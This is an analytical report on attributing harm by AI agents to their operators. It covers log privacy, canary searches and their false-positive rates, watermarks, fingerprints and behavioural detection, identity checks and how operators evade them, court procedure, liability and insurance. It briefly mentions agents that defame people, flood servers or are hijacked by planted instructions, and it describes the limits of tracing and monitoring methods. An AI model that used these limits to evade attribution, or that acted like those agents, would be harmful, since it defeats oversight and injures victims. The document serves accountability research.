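### Privacy and access to logs

An agent's log may contain its user's emails, medical questions and business plans, as well as information about strangers whose pages the agent read. EU data protection law generally limits organisations to the personal data they need, for as long as they need it. An investigator would prefer that they log more and keep it longer, because nobody knows in advance which of millions of sessions will matter.

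Access rules could ease this conflict. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep logs for a default period, extend it when an incident needs investigation, and include redacted logs in ordinary incident reports, with fuller ones available to investigators on request. When the operator is unknown, the victim could send the vendor the post's text, time and identifier. The vendor would then search for matching sessions, preserve any it finds past their normal deletion date, and release the customer's identity only after a lawful request. Other customers' sessions would expire as usual.

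Such searches could invade privacy. A company might invent a complaint to find out whether a competitor's agent had handled a leaked document. To prevent this, the vendor could give every complainant the same acknowledgement, whether or not it found a match, and limit searches to public posts or other actions that the victim can document. The victim would then not know whether applying to court was worthwhile, so an independent body might have to see the result first.

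Technical measures can also reduce how much readable text companies keep. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of each event and can disclose one event without disclosing the others. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their digests, so the hash chain still verifies after the personal data is gone.

A vendor could use digests to trace public posts. It would delete the text of each post that a model wrote but keep the post's digest, along with the time and account. If a victim supplied a post months later, the vendor could compute its digest and look for a match. This would work only for exact copies, since changing a single apostrophe produces a different digest. Someone with access to the stored digests could guess the text of short posts and check for matches, so the vendor would still have to restrict access and set a deletion date.

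## Tracing an agent that carries no identifier

Investigators match a post to a model session by searching the vendor's logs for the words the agent posted. An agent that scrapes pages or probes a server may leave no words to search for. Someone can instead plant a canary, which is distinctive content that the agent will read, and ask model vendors to search their models' inputs for it. Chocron and colleagues designed and tested a procedure for doing this.

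### How a canary search works

Suppose that a man realises the stranger he has been messaging is an AI agent running a romance scam. The search has four steps:

1. He reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or the messaging platform's abuse team. That body takes over his side of the conversation and sends a reply containing a canary.
2. It notes when the agent reads the reply, say 14:03:07, and allows a margin on either side for delays and clock errors. It sends the canary and this time window to each participating vendor.
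3. Each vendor searches the inputs of every session active in the window and ranks the sessions that match.
4. The vendor reviews the candidates. It can warn the customer, slow the agent down or suspend the account, or it can report the match so that the authorised body can seek the customer's name through legal process.

The vendor runs the search, so the authorised body never sees other customers' sessions. Operators do not have to register anything in advance. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to authenticate, limit and record requests to prevent misuse.

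Planting a canary is easy when the agent answers messages, but harder when the agent chooses where to go, because the authorised body must guess its next destination. An agent that checks one page every hour or works through a company's staff list is predictable. One that attacks a certain type of organisation is much harder to predict. In these cases, investigators can plant canaries in several likely places, each with a tripwire, such as a file that raises an alert when something opens it. They can also use the time of the alert to set the search window.

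MJ Rathbun would have been a good candidate for tracing with a canary. It answered comments on GitHub for 59 hours, so GitHub's staff could have posted a comment containing a canary and asked vendors to search for it.

If the agent has stopped running by the time the report arrives, investigators can search only for text it has already read. Chocron and colleagues accept any text that is long enough and unique within the window, so an unusual file name on the victim's server might work.

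### Exact text and meaning

An exact-text canary is a distinctive string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a customer-service message. The vendor searches its logs for that string. This produces almost no accidental matches, because two sessions are very unlikely to contain the same long random code. In the tests, the search found every code that reached the model.

Some codes never reach the model intact, because speech recognition can transcribe them wrongly and an agent may summarise a page or shorten old messages before passing them on. Chocron and colleagues ran marked web pages through common text-extraction tools. Most tools kept nearly all of the best-placed visible codes. When a language model did the extraction, more than 60% of each of these codes got through.

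Innocent agents may also read a code posted on a public page. If GitHub's staff had posted a canary in a public comment, other people's coding assistants might have read it, and their sessions would have matched too. A website can avoid this by showing each visitor a different code. On a shared page, the vendor would have to check which of the matching sessions also wrote the agent's replies.

The other kind of canary is carried by meaning. It is a property of the content, such as an angry tone, a topic or the layout of a page, and it can survive a change of wording. The vendor detects it with a classifier, a program trained to recognise that property. One angry message identifies nobody, so the authorised body plants a combination:

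- It starts with a list of n properties that fit the situation and are about equally common in ordinary content.
- It secretly picks k of them at random and works them into what the agent will read.
- A session matches if the classifier finds at least m of those k properties.

A list of 30 properties with k = 5 gives 142,506 possible combinations. If each property appears in a tenth of ordinary sessions, independently of the others, an ordinary session will contain at least three of the chosen five about 0.9% of the time, and at least four about 0.05% of the time. Raising m therefore reduces false matches, but the vendor will also miss the right session more often.

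### How well it worked

Chocron and colleagues tested canaries carried by meaning in three settings. For conversations, they generated 200,000 synthetic chats with a small language model and planted each property by rewriting one of the user's messages. For the web, they marked 10,000 real pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. For hacking, they built an agent that attacks practice websites to find a hidden code. The table gives the results with five planted properties.

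| Setting | Properties that had to match | Marked cases found | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking tests | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Requiring all five properties in the web setting cuts the false-positive rate to 2.0%, but the search then finds only 86.3% of marked pages.

These figures come from favourable conditions. The conversations were synthetic and covered everyday requests for help. A vendor's real logs also contain code, contracts and other material, so the false-positive rate there could be quite different. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, and Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have found more properties partly for that reason. They did not compare examples of equal length.

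The hacking result is the least certain. The search found 27 of 28 marked sessions, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. The false-positive rate is based on only 150 unmarked sessions. The researchers also chose the classifier's sensitivity after seeing how different settings performed, and they discarded any marked page on which the classifier recognised none of the planted properties. Both choices probably make the result look slightly better than it is.

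A determined operator can lower the match rate, usually at some cost to the agent's own work.

### Why a match is usually wrong

Even a false-positive rate of 1.5% can flag many unrelated sessions, because a vendor may have to search a large number of them to find the one involved in the harm. If 50,000 sessions were active in the window, that rate would flag about 750 of them, and the web rate of 10.6% would flag about 5,300.

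A stricter rule helps. When Chocron and colleagues planted nine properties in a conversation and required six, the search found 79.0% of marked conversations and wrongly flagged 0.20% of unmarked ones. Suppose that the responsible session is among the 50,000. The expected number of innocent matches is

50,000 × 0.002 = 100,

and the expected number of correct matches is 0.79. The chance that any given match is the right one is therefore

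0.79 / (0.79 + 100) ≈ 0.8%.

A vendor that suspended every matching account would punish about 100 innocent customers and still miss the right one a fifth of the time.

The authorised body can repeat the search with a new random choice of properties. About 0.2% of the 100 innocent sessions should match again, an average of 0.2 sessions. The responsible session has about a 62% chance of matching both times (0.79 × 0.79). A session that matches twice is therefore the responsible one about 76% of the time.

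| Rule | Chance of finding the responsible session | Innocent sessions expected to match | Chance that a given match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match in one round | 79% | 100 | 0.8% |
| Match in both of two rounds | 62% | 0.2 | 76% |
| Match in at least two of three rounds | 89% | 0.6 | 60% |
| Match in all three rounds | 49% | 0.0004 | Over 99% |

These figures assume that the rounds are independent, so that an innocent session that matched once is no more likely than any other to match again. This is probably too optimistic, because a long, varied session contains many properties and could match almost any selection. In the hacking tests, the average unmarked session triggered 6.3 of the 28 property detectors. Chocron and colleagues point out that the frequency of each property does not show how often the properties occur together. If a tenth of the falsely matched sessions matched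 again, ten innocent sessions would remain after two rounds, and a double match would be right only about 6% of the time.

Large customers cause a similar problem. An agent may start a new session between rounds, so the vendor would have to compare accounts instead of sessions. An account with 500 sessions in each window has about a 63% chance of at least one false match in any given round. A start-up that runs agents for thousands of clients would therefore keep appearing among the suspects.

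Narrowing the search is often an easier way to reduce false matches. If a precise time cut the number of sessions from 50,000 to 500, one unrelated session would match on average, and a match in a single round would be right about 44% of the time. The vendor can also compare the candidates with other evidence. In the romance scam, the victim has the agent's replies, and a session that produced those exact sentences is almost certainly the right one. Chocron and colleagues intend the search to produce a short list for people to review, and vendors should probably use it that way because a single match can so often be wrong.

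Exact-text canaries mostly avoid these problems because they hardly ever match by accident. They should be the first choice whenever the operator seems careless.

### Watermarks and model fingerprints

Watermarks and model fingerprints are evidence of where a text came from. A model's developer adds a watermark on purpose, while a fingerprint comes from the model's natural characteristics (*AdaptPrint*, 2026).

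A common kind of watermark works on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. At each step, a secret key divides the possible tokens into a green list and a red list, and the software nudges the model towards green. Someone with the key can later count the green tokens. If half of all tokens are green by chance, a text of T tokens containing G green ones has the score

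z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4).

An unmarked 200-token message should contain about 100 green tokens. If a message of that length contains 140, z is about 5.7. Well under one in ten million unmarked messages would score that high by chance.

A detected watermark is strong evidence that a particular model wrote the message, but the output of all that model's customers carries the same watermark. Fingerprints have the same limit. Chocron and colleagues argue that both methods are unsuited to attribution because they examine a model's output, while only the vendor's records connect a session to an account. A canary gives the vendor something to look up in those records.

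But a vendor could put a customer number in the watermark. *XMark* (2026) calls ordinary watermarks "zero-bit" because they can verify a text but cannot trace it to a user. A multi-bit watermark carries a message, and 32 bits are enough for about 4.3 billion account codes. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recovered 32-bit messages from 200 tokens of text 89.8% of the time, compared with 20.8% for an earlier method.

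*HiMark* (2026) reports 90% extraction accuracy for 32 bits in 300 tokens, even after paraphrasing. It matters whether that figure counts whole messages or single bits. A method that gets each bit right 90% of the time, with independent errors and no error correction, recovers a whole 32-bit code only about 3% of the time. Few of the wrong codes would match a real customer, about one in 4,300 if the vendor had a million accounts and errors were random.

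Account watermarks would help in cases like MJ Rathbun's 1,100-word post, because anyone could send the text to the vendor, which could trace it to an account even after deleting the session. They would also let the vendor trace everything its customers publish, including a whistleblower's anonymous letter. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) recommends anonymising or encrypting the embedded messages, and warns against using a watermark as the only evidence in high-stakes cases.

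Many agents cause harm without publishing any text. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a watermark in the model's words is largely lost when those words become a simple command such as "bookmark" or "send email". Some researchers mark the agent's choices instead. *AgentMark* (2026) hides an identifier in how an agent chooses among possible next actions, without changing how often it would choose each one. The software around the model adds the mark, so an operator who controls that software can omit the mark. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026) demonstrates that others can also forge such a mark, offers a partial defence, and describes watermarks as "provenance signals, not authentication infrastructure".

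Fingerprints are most useful for deciding which vendor to ask. *Say Shibboleth* reviews earlier methods, including one that identifies a model's version from its answers to eight questions and another that distinguishes five vendors' models with 97% accuracy from the text of their replies. If five vendors each had 50,000 sessions in the window, searching only the right vendor's sessions would cut the expected number of innocent matches from 500 to 100.

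### Recognising agents by their behaviour

Websites can also recognise agents by how they behave. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test website. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students' pointers moved across the page. The agents also typed and scrolled differently from one another. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared six web agents with people, combining behavioural evidence of this sort with request timing and technical details of the connection.

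Coding agents can be identified mainly by how they describe their work. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) reported an F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false detections, of 0.972 out of 1 for telling five agents apart. A follow-up, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), removed the agents' names and signatures from the 33,580 contributions and ran harder tests. Titles, descriptions and change messages were still enough to identify most agents, while the code itself added almost nothing.

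*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) analyzes encrypted traffic between users and 50 agents. Encryption hides the words, but packet sizes and timing still differ from agent to agent.

| Study | What it tells apart | F1 in familiar conditions | F1 in a harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Seven browsing agents and people | 0.999 from behaviour | 0.63–0.80 on a task left out of training |
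| Kang and colleagues | Six web agents and people | 1.00 after a full visit | Just over 0.60 after three requests |
| Ghaleb, follow-up | Five coding agents | 0.81 from text alone | 0.75 on later work, 0.74 on unfamiliar projects |
| Zhang and colleagues | 50 agents, from traffic | 0.87 | Above 0.80 with unfamiliar agents included |

The near-perfect scores come from tests that closely resembled the training data. Kang and colleagues gave each agent the same instructions 30 times on the same pages, and warn that accuracy may fall as companies update their agents. Wang and colleagues found that adding browser characteristics raised the scores on unfamiliar tasks to between 0.93 and 0.97. But those characteristics largely reflected the machines the agents ran on, so the classifier may have been recognising the researchers' computers.

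Averages can also hide poor results for less common agents. In Ghaleb's follow-up, the F1 score was 0.96 when each agent counted in proportion to its number of contributions, but 0.84 when all five counted equally. For Claude Code, which made 1.4% of the contributions, it was 0.56. The score for distinguishing agents' work from people's was 0.89, which leaves enough errors that a project should not ban a contributor on this evidence alone.

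Even a perfect classifier of this kind would identify only the product. Wang and colleagues list about 6 million users for Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, so recognising it on a website leaves that many possible operators. The method also cannot distinguish two agents built on identical systems. It is more useful for detecting that an agent is present. When Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, the controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents, and that one is listed in Cloudflare's directory of bots that identify themselves.

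The traffic method requires observing the connection between the user and the agent, which the user's internet provider can do but a victim cannot. Police who already suspected someone might use it, with legal authority, to check whether that person was running a particular agent at the time. The method would also expose innocent people, because the agents they use can reveal their occupations. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 49 real participants, and their top three guesses from 12 broad occupational groups included the correct one 69.1% of the time.

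An agent's posts may also resemble its owner's. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, compared the posts of 10,659 agents on Moltbook with their owners' posts on Twitter/X. On a measure of text similarity, agents scored 0.288 with their own owners and 0.205 with randomly chosen ones. The difference is real but far too small to pick one owner out of thousands. Across 43 features of topic, values, mood and style, the median correlation between agent and owner was only 0.067.

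Information that agents reveal directly is more useful. Luo and colleagues found that 34.6% of the agents had disclosed personal information about their owners, such as their jobs, health or finances, that was not in the agents' public profiles. An investigator could combine a few such details to narrow the search, but a stalker could do the same. The details may also be wrong, because language models produce false statements and a malicious operator can give an agent a false life story.

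### What these methods cannot reach

Canary tracing does not work on self-hosted agents, because no vendor receives the content. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their procedure. Canary tracing can still identify malicious operators who use hosted models. They cite a lone operator who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. As downloadable models improve, fewer such operators will need hosted ones. Tracing can still work when an operator rents an open model from a hosting company, but investigators may have to ask many companies that offer the same model.

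For a self-hosted agent, investigators can still use its network address, the accounts it uses and its resemblance to known agents. Only the address and the accounts can help identify a particular operator, and a careful operator can prevent both from revealing who they are.

The procedure also depends on vendors having stored the text and searching it honestly. A vendor in another country may ignore the request, and the vendor may itself be the operator. If Hugging Face had planted a canary during the July intrusion, OpenAI would have found it only by searching its own research sessions as well as its customers' sessions.

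Planted content also produces no match if the agent's model never reads it. The bicycle-parts firm could have put a code on its price pages, but the retailer's agent may have been stuck in a loop in which ordinary software kept requesting pages without sending them to the model. A badly placed canary fails to identify the operator without incriminating anyone.

A failed search is weak evidence of who was responsible. Suppose investigators think it 80% likely that an agent uses a participating vendor and has read the canary. They run one round that finds the right session 79% of the time, and they rule out every candidate. The probability falls only to about 46%, so it would be too early to conclude that the agent is self-hosted.

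## From an account to a responsible person, and who pays when none is found

A successful technical trace ends with an account at a model vendor, a hosting provider or a platform. The account may belong to the retailer whose agent flooded the bicycle-parts firm, to a reseller with thousands of customers, or to someone whose login the operator stole. To find out which, investigators need companies' customer records, and often a court order to see them.

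| Company | What it usually knows about a customer | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Email address or phone number, payment record, login addresses, sometimes an identity document | The customer may be a reseller |
| Hosting provider | Much the same, plus which machine the customer rented and when | Some accept cryptocurrency and ask for little else |
| Bank or card issuer | Legal name, date of birth and address | Stolen and prepaid cards |
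| Domain registrar | Contact details, including a working email address or phone number | The name may be invented |

The payment record is often the best lead, because banks must verify a customer's identity before providing a service, which is called a know-your-customer check. An American bank must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify them using documents or databases. Investigators can therefore get a verified name through the card's issuer, even if the vendor stores only part of the card number.

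Model vendors have started making similar checks, but only for some customers. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for "a few use cases". Individuals show a physical passport or other official photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give a legal name, address and registration number. Persona, an outside company, holds the images, and Anthropic discloses identity data to outsiders only in response to valid legal process. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes similar checks for certain models and features. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to return under a new account after a ban. Customers who fail the check keep the access they already had.

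### How operators get round identity checks

Stealing an account avoids the check. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group, Storm-2139, that collected customers' login credentials from public sources, used them to enter AI accounts, and resold access. Investigators following the vendor's records would have reached customers whose only fault was leaving a credential exposed.

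Resellers hide their customers in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of other customers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports a government warning that some intermediaries also remove the metadata that would identify a customer. According to ASIS International, a congressional committee found in spring 2026 that Chinese users still had access through proxies and resellers despite tighter controls.

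Anthropic says it attributed each of the three campaigns with high confidence. Supposedly unrelated accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests, and Anthropic used request metadata to identify particular researchers at one of the companies. Records of the accounts' activity were useful even though the sign-up checks had failed. But the campaigns involved more than 16 million exchanges, and a single agent would leave far fewer records to compare.

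Genuine identity documents and company registrations can also mislead investigators. Someone can pay a stranger to pass the selfie check, buy an account that has already passed, or register a company with no real business. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a rule requiring them to report their owners to it, so a registration number may lead investigators only to a hired agent's address.

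Stricter checks would therefore make the least difference with careless retailers, who already pay with their own cards, and skilled criminals, who steal accounts. They should help most with operators in between, who would type a false name into a form but would not buy a forged passport. But many innocent customers would also have to hand over sensitive documents. In October 2025, the chat service Discord reported that hackers might have obtained ID photographs of about 70,000 users through a customer-support contractor. That is a good reason to reserve document checks for riskier uses, as vendors mostly do now. OpenAI, for example, says its programme for cybersecurity work has required individual users to have a hardware security key since 1 October 2026, which makes a stolen password much less useful.

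### Proposed checks on cloud customers

American proposals for compulsory identity checks are not aimed at finding the operators of harmful agents. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers (Akin Gump, *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements*, 2024). The draft also covered resellers and would have required cloud companies to report foreigners who trained large AI models on their machines, according to Lawfare. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as not finalised.

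A bill drafted for the US Congress (2026) would order the department to impose such checks. Another, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department apply export controls to the use of advanced chips over the internet. Latham & Watkins reported that the House passed that bill on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. Freshfields thought it might become law as part of the annual defence act. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* objects that the Senate text covers customers who rent bare machines but not the same customers when they train models on a managed service.

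These measures mainly concern who trains powerful models and who uses advanced chips. The customer checks would not cover an American retailer that rents a small machine to look up bicycle prices, however much damage its agent did. A rule designed for attribution would have to cover domestic customers and ordinary model use, so it would affect far more people.

### Getting a name through the courts

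A company that knows the operator's name will rarely disclose it on request. In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed defendant, a "John Doe", and ask the court for permission to send subpoenas before the usual exchange of evidence begins. The victim subpoenas the company behind the account or address, then any other company that answer points to, and replaces "John Doe" with the operator's name once it is known. English courts can reach the same result with a Norwich Pharmacal order, which requires someone innocently mixed up in wrongdoing to disclose who did it.

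Microsoft filed a John Doe suit against the group Storm-2139 in December 2024. It sued ten people it knew only by their websites and tools, according to CyberScoop. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on and unsealed the case in January. Members then speculated online about who the defendants were, and some apparently emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. By 27 February, Microsoft had named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations, The Record reported.

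Three months is fast, but Microsoft has investigators, the group had attacked Microsoft's own service, and the defendants talked. A small firm would depend much more on subpoenas, and the lawyer's fees would usually exceed one night's lost sales.

| Legal step | Who can use it | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| US preservation request, which makes a provider keep existing records | Police and other government bodies | Takes effect on receipt; lasts 90 days, renewable for 90 more |
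| Subpoena in a John Doe suit | Victim | Often one to three months for each company |
| Criminal subpoena or search warrant | Police and prosecutors | Days to weeks |
| EU production order sent directly to a provider in another member state | Police and prosecutors, with a judge's approval for the most sensitive data | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency |
| Mutual legal assistance between governments | Police and prosecutors | About 10 months for requests to the US, according to a 2013 presidential review |
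| Civil request for evidence through a foreign court | Victim | Several months to more than a year |

Delays add up when one company's answer only identifies another company. Suppose an agent floods the parts firm's server on 1 March. The firm sues on 15 March and gets permission for a subpoena on 5 April. On 15 May the hosting provider names a start-up that runs agents for other businesses. If the start-up's model vendor deletes text after 30 days, the record of the session was deleted about six weeks earlier. The firm should therefore write to every likely company on the first day and ask it to keep its records. But a company that is not a party to the case generally has no duty to comply before it receives a subpoena, so the firm may want to persuade the police to send a preservation request.

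American law also protects what a customer wrote more strongly than the customer's name. The Stored Communications Act bars the providers it covers from giving the contents of messages to private litigants, but allows them to give subscriber details. The police normally need a warrant for the contents. Courts have not settled whether the Act covers model vendors.

Anonymous speakers have further protection. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey court required a company suing over anonymous posts to try to notify the posters and show evidence for its claim before it could learn their names. Many American courts now apply a similar test. A victim like Shambaugh would probably have to show that the statements were false before a court unmasked the operator. This prevents companies from suing just to identify their critics, but meeting the test takes time, and the deadline for defamation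 claims is only a year in many states.

Getting evidence from another country is slowest for private victims. The EU's quick orders, available since August 2026, are only for criminal cases. A British firm can ask an American court for evidence from an American vendor under a law known as section 1782, without going through either government. If the records are in a country whose courts do not cooperate, the firm may have no practical way to get them.

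### Who is liable once the operator is known

Courts will probably not treat an AI agent as a legal person. An agent "cannot pay fines or damages", according to a 2026 overview by the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, so victims have to base a claim on what a person or company did.

Negligence requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm resulting from that failure. The retailer was clearly careless when it forgot to limit its agent's retries. But the parts firm lost only sales, and many courts refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial loss. In the United States, the firm might do better with trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's property, because the flood of requests stopped its server from working.

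Agency law holds a principal responsible for what someone else does with the principal's authority. An operator can give authority through instructions and settings, or by repeatedly letting the agent do something. A business may also be bound if its conduct led others to believe the agent could act for it, or if it knowingly accepted the benefits of the agent's action afterwards. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's wrong advice about fares. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American court let job applicants pursue claims against the vendor of a screening tool as the employers' agent, so a vendor may also be directly liable.

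In a product liability claim, the victim argues that the agent itself was defective. They might say that its maker should have limited its requests or required a person to approve risky actions.

California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or show that someone else was at fault.

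| Legal basis | Careless operator | Hijacked agent | Agent acting outside its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Good claim, if the law covers the type of loss | Depends on whether the operator ignored a known weakness | Depends on whether this kind of act was foreseeable |
| Agency | Good claim when the agent was doing its assigned job | Weak, because an outsider gave the instructions | Disputed, especially if the instructions were vague |
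| Product liability | Weak if the settings caused the harm | Good if the maker left out reasonable protection | Good if the agent lacked safeguards, but hard to prove |
| Bar on blaming the AI | Rarely matters | Operator can still blame the hijacker | Removes the operator's most obvious excuse |

An operator whose agent was hijacked will say that a criminal caused the harm. That excuse is getting weaker because planted instructions are a well-known danger. A court could find an operator careless for letting an agent with access to a bank account read strangers' web pages.

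The Californian law removes an excuse, but the victim must still prove the rest of the claim. Defamation, for example, generally requires that the defendant was at least careless about whether the statement was true. An operator who told an agent to handle criticism without asking first, as MJ Rathbun's did, may never have seen the false statement, so the victim would have to argue that letting the agent publish unchecked was careless. A public figure would have a harder case, because American law requires public figures to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true.

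Srinivasan points out that the Californian law does not settle which company should pay when several companies' agents work together. A person may have chosen the first agent while the software chose the others. One option Srinivasan suggests is to presume that the developer of the agent that handed out the work is mainly responsible, unless the developer can show otherwise. This would give the victim one company to sue, although that company might have had no control over the other agents.

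### Europe's new product liability rules

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a victim can claim against a product's maker without finding the person who was using it. The Directive treats software as a product and does not require proof that the maker was careless. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December that year.

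Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage. Once their claim looks plausible, they can ask a court to make the defendant disclose evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the defendant refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. The three-year limit starts only when the claimant knows, or should know, whom to sue, but the right to sue normally expires after ten years.

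If the maker is outside the EU, the importer or the maker's EU representative is also liable. If the victim cannot identify any of these businesses, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. According to EUbusiness, the aim is to ensure that a victim can always claim from a business within the EU.

For agents, identifying the product may therefore be enough. A fingerprint that cannot distinguish one customer from another might still show which company's agent deleted a family's photographs. A third party's contribution to the harm also does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim, so the maker of a badly protected agent could not avoid liability by blaming an unknown hijacker.

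But the Directive leaves out most of the harms described so far. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data that they do not use for work. The bicycle-parts company therefore has no claim, and neither does the victim of a romance scam who lost only money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies that sell agents under their own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. The Directive also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business. If a criminal's agent works as its maker intended, it may be hard to show that it was defective.

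A proposed companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault easier to prove in claims by companies as well as individuals, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such a law after the recent agent incidents. The European Parliament's centrist groups disagree about it, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Even the withdrawn proposal would mostly have helped claimants prove a case against a known defendant.

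### When the victim has only a list of suspects

If nobody can be held liable, the victim bears the loss. The parts firm might have cyber insurance, but such policies often exclude the first eight to twelve hours of lost business, which could be the whole night.

Courts have occasionally helped victims who could not say which of several defendants harmed them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired towards their companion at the same time, and a pellet hit him in the eye, but he could not show whose gun it came from. Under a rule called alternative liability, the court made each hunter liable for the full damage unless he could prove the shot was not his.

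The rule requires that every defendant was careless and, normally, that the victim sues everyone who might have caused the harm. It could work if two retailers' badly configured agents hit the parts firm's server on the same night and nobody could tell from the logs which one crashed it. It would not work for a list of accounts from a canary search, because the hundred customers who match by accident have done nothing wrong and a court has no reason to make them prove their innocence.

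With a shorter list, the difficulty is that courts are often reluctant to decide a case on a probability alone. They would want evidence specific to the account, such as a transcript. In the earlier illustration, an account that matched two rounds of canaries was the right one 76% of the time, which is above the civil standard of "more likely than not". Courts are still right to be cautious here, because the 76% assumes that the matches are independent.

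*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) went further. The plaintiff developed a tumour many years after her mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, often from the same formula, and she could not find out which had supplied her mother. California's Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

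If liability for harm by agents were split by market share, three vendors with 40%, 30% and 20% of the market would pay £4,000, £3,000 and £2,000 towards a £10,000 loss. The victim would bear the remaining £1,000.

The conditions for market-share liability rarely hold for agents. The DES pills were interchangeable and equally dangerous, while models differ, and much of the danger comes from an operator's instructions and settings. It is also unclear how to measure the market, since a vendor with many customers may serve few agents of the relevant kind. Market-share liability would best fit a hidden flaw in one open model that many companies host, because every copy would carry the same danger. Even then, the calculation would miss self-hosted copies, and the hosts could argue they did not create the flaw. American courts have seldom extended *Sindell* beyond DES, and some states reject it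 altogether.

### Making vendors or platforms pay

Lawmakers could instead make the model vendor pay whenever its model is involved in a harm and the operator remains unknown. The argument is that vendors earn money from agents, can spread losses across many customers, and are well placed to prevent some of those losses. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) for certain harms caused by AI, so that developers give more weight to the risks they create.

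Vendors can reasonably object that they may not know when an agent has sent the same harmless-looking request a million times. Fear of liability could lead them to read more of their customers' sessions and refuse small customers they cannot easily check, which would give malicious operators another reason to self-host. Contracts can shift some of the cost back to customers, but a vendor cannot collect from a customer whose identity it does not know. In one set of terms for cybersecurity access, OpenAI requires the customer to cover third parties' losses if someone uses the customer's credentials in breach of those terms.

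A narrower rule could follow the EU's treatment of distributors. If a victim showed that a vendor's model was involved in the harm, the vendor would have a month to give a court the name of a real, reachable customer, or pay for the harm itself. Resellers would have the same choice. Vendors would then have a financial reason to check identities and keep account records, without paying for everything their customers do. This seems the most promising proposal for hosted agents, although the victim would still have to link the agent to a model session, which is difficult. The rule would also discourage anonymous accounts, and vendors might hand over names too readily, so a judge should approve each request for a name.

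Platforms are easier for victims to find, because the harm often happens there, but American law generally protects them from liability for what users post, and EU law protects hosts until they know about illegal content. Removing that protection for posts by agents would encourage platforms to delete anything that looked automated, including posts by people. It would also make little sense in the parts firm's case, where the affected service is itself the victim.

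### Insurance and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance would ensure that an identified operator could pay. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) suggested that owners might need a policy before letting an agent speak in public, and that insurers' requirements could then influence how people build agents. Arbel and colleagues' A-corps, AI-run companies that could own property and be sued in their own names, would offer another source of money. An A-corp with almost no assets could still leave its victims with nothing, unless the law also required insurance or minimum capital.

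Insurers have little history of agent losses to use in pricing policies, and some are trying to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard insurance wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Policies also commonly exclude deliberate harm by the customer. The larger problem for victims is that they cannot find the insurer without finding the operator, and an operator who is hiding from the police will not buy a policy anyway.

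When an unidentified vehicle injures someone, motor insurance uses a fund to compensate the victim. Every EU country must have a body that does this, and in Britain the Motor Insurers' Bureau does it with money from insurers. Insured drivers therefore bear the cost through their premiums.

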